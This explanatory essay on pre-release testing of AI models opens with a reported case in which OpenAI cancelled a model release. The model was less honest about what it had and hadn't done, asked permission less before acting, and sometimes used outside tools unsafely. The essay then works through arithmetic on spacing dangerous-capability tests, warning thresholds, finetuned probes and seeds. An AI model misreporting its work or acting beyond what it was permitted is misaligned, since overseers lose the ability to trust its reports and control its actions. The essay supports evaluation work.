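Averages are an unreliable basis for decisions about a particular model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools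 when this might be unsafe. An overall capability score would have shown the improvement but not these problems.

OpenAI found the problem by testing a model that was nearly ready for release. No published forecast had predicted it, and a theory of emergent abilities might not have helped, because the model's behavior had worsened while its abilities improved. The case is good evidence for thorough testing before release, but weaker evidence that such testing is enough, since OpenAI had already trained the model and researchers had used it internally.

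### Spacing the tests

How often a developer should test depends on how fast a capability grows and how long a response takes. Suppose that 50% success on the ten-step attack is unacceptable, which corresponds to 0.933 per step. Suppose also that the failure rate per step halves every 90 days, tests take 10 days, and safeguards take 60 days to put in place. If the developer sets the warning level at 0.8 per step, the model will take 142 days to go from there to the unacceptable level. It may cross the warning level just after a test, so the gap between tests can be at most 142 − 70 = 72 days.

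If progress is twice as fast, the 142 days shrink to 71 and the permitted gap to a single day. Lowering the warning level to 0.6 per step widens the gap to 46 days. A developer who is unsure about the pace should therefore set a low warning level and test often. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities rather than only extrapolate trends.

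An early warning level is practical only with continuous scores, because a model that completes each step with probability 0.6 will probably fail all 100 attempts at the whole attack. Testers should therefore score each step separately, and they can measure later steps by completing the earlier ones for the model. They should also count how often the model recovers from errors, and repeat the tests whenever reinforcement learning, new tools or a larger reasoning budget changes what it can do, since a schedule based only on pretraining compute would miss these changes.

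Finetuned probes can give earlier warning. If a copy of the model learns a step from a few hundred examples, the original may be close to learning it too. The developer should repeat the probe with different sets of examples, because Snell and colleagues' forecasts sometimes changed greatly from one set to another. The finetuned copy may itself be dangerous, so it needs the same safeguards as a model past the threshold.

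Training with several random seeds makes developers less likely to miss an ability that only some runs produce. If 30% of training runs at some size produce an ability, one run has a 30% chance of showing it, while five runs have an 83% chance of showing it at least once. Few developers can repeat their largest run, but they can repeat smaller runs and the finetuning. If the results split into two groups, the more capable group is the safer basis for planning the next large run.
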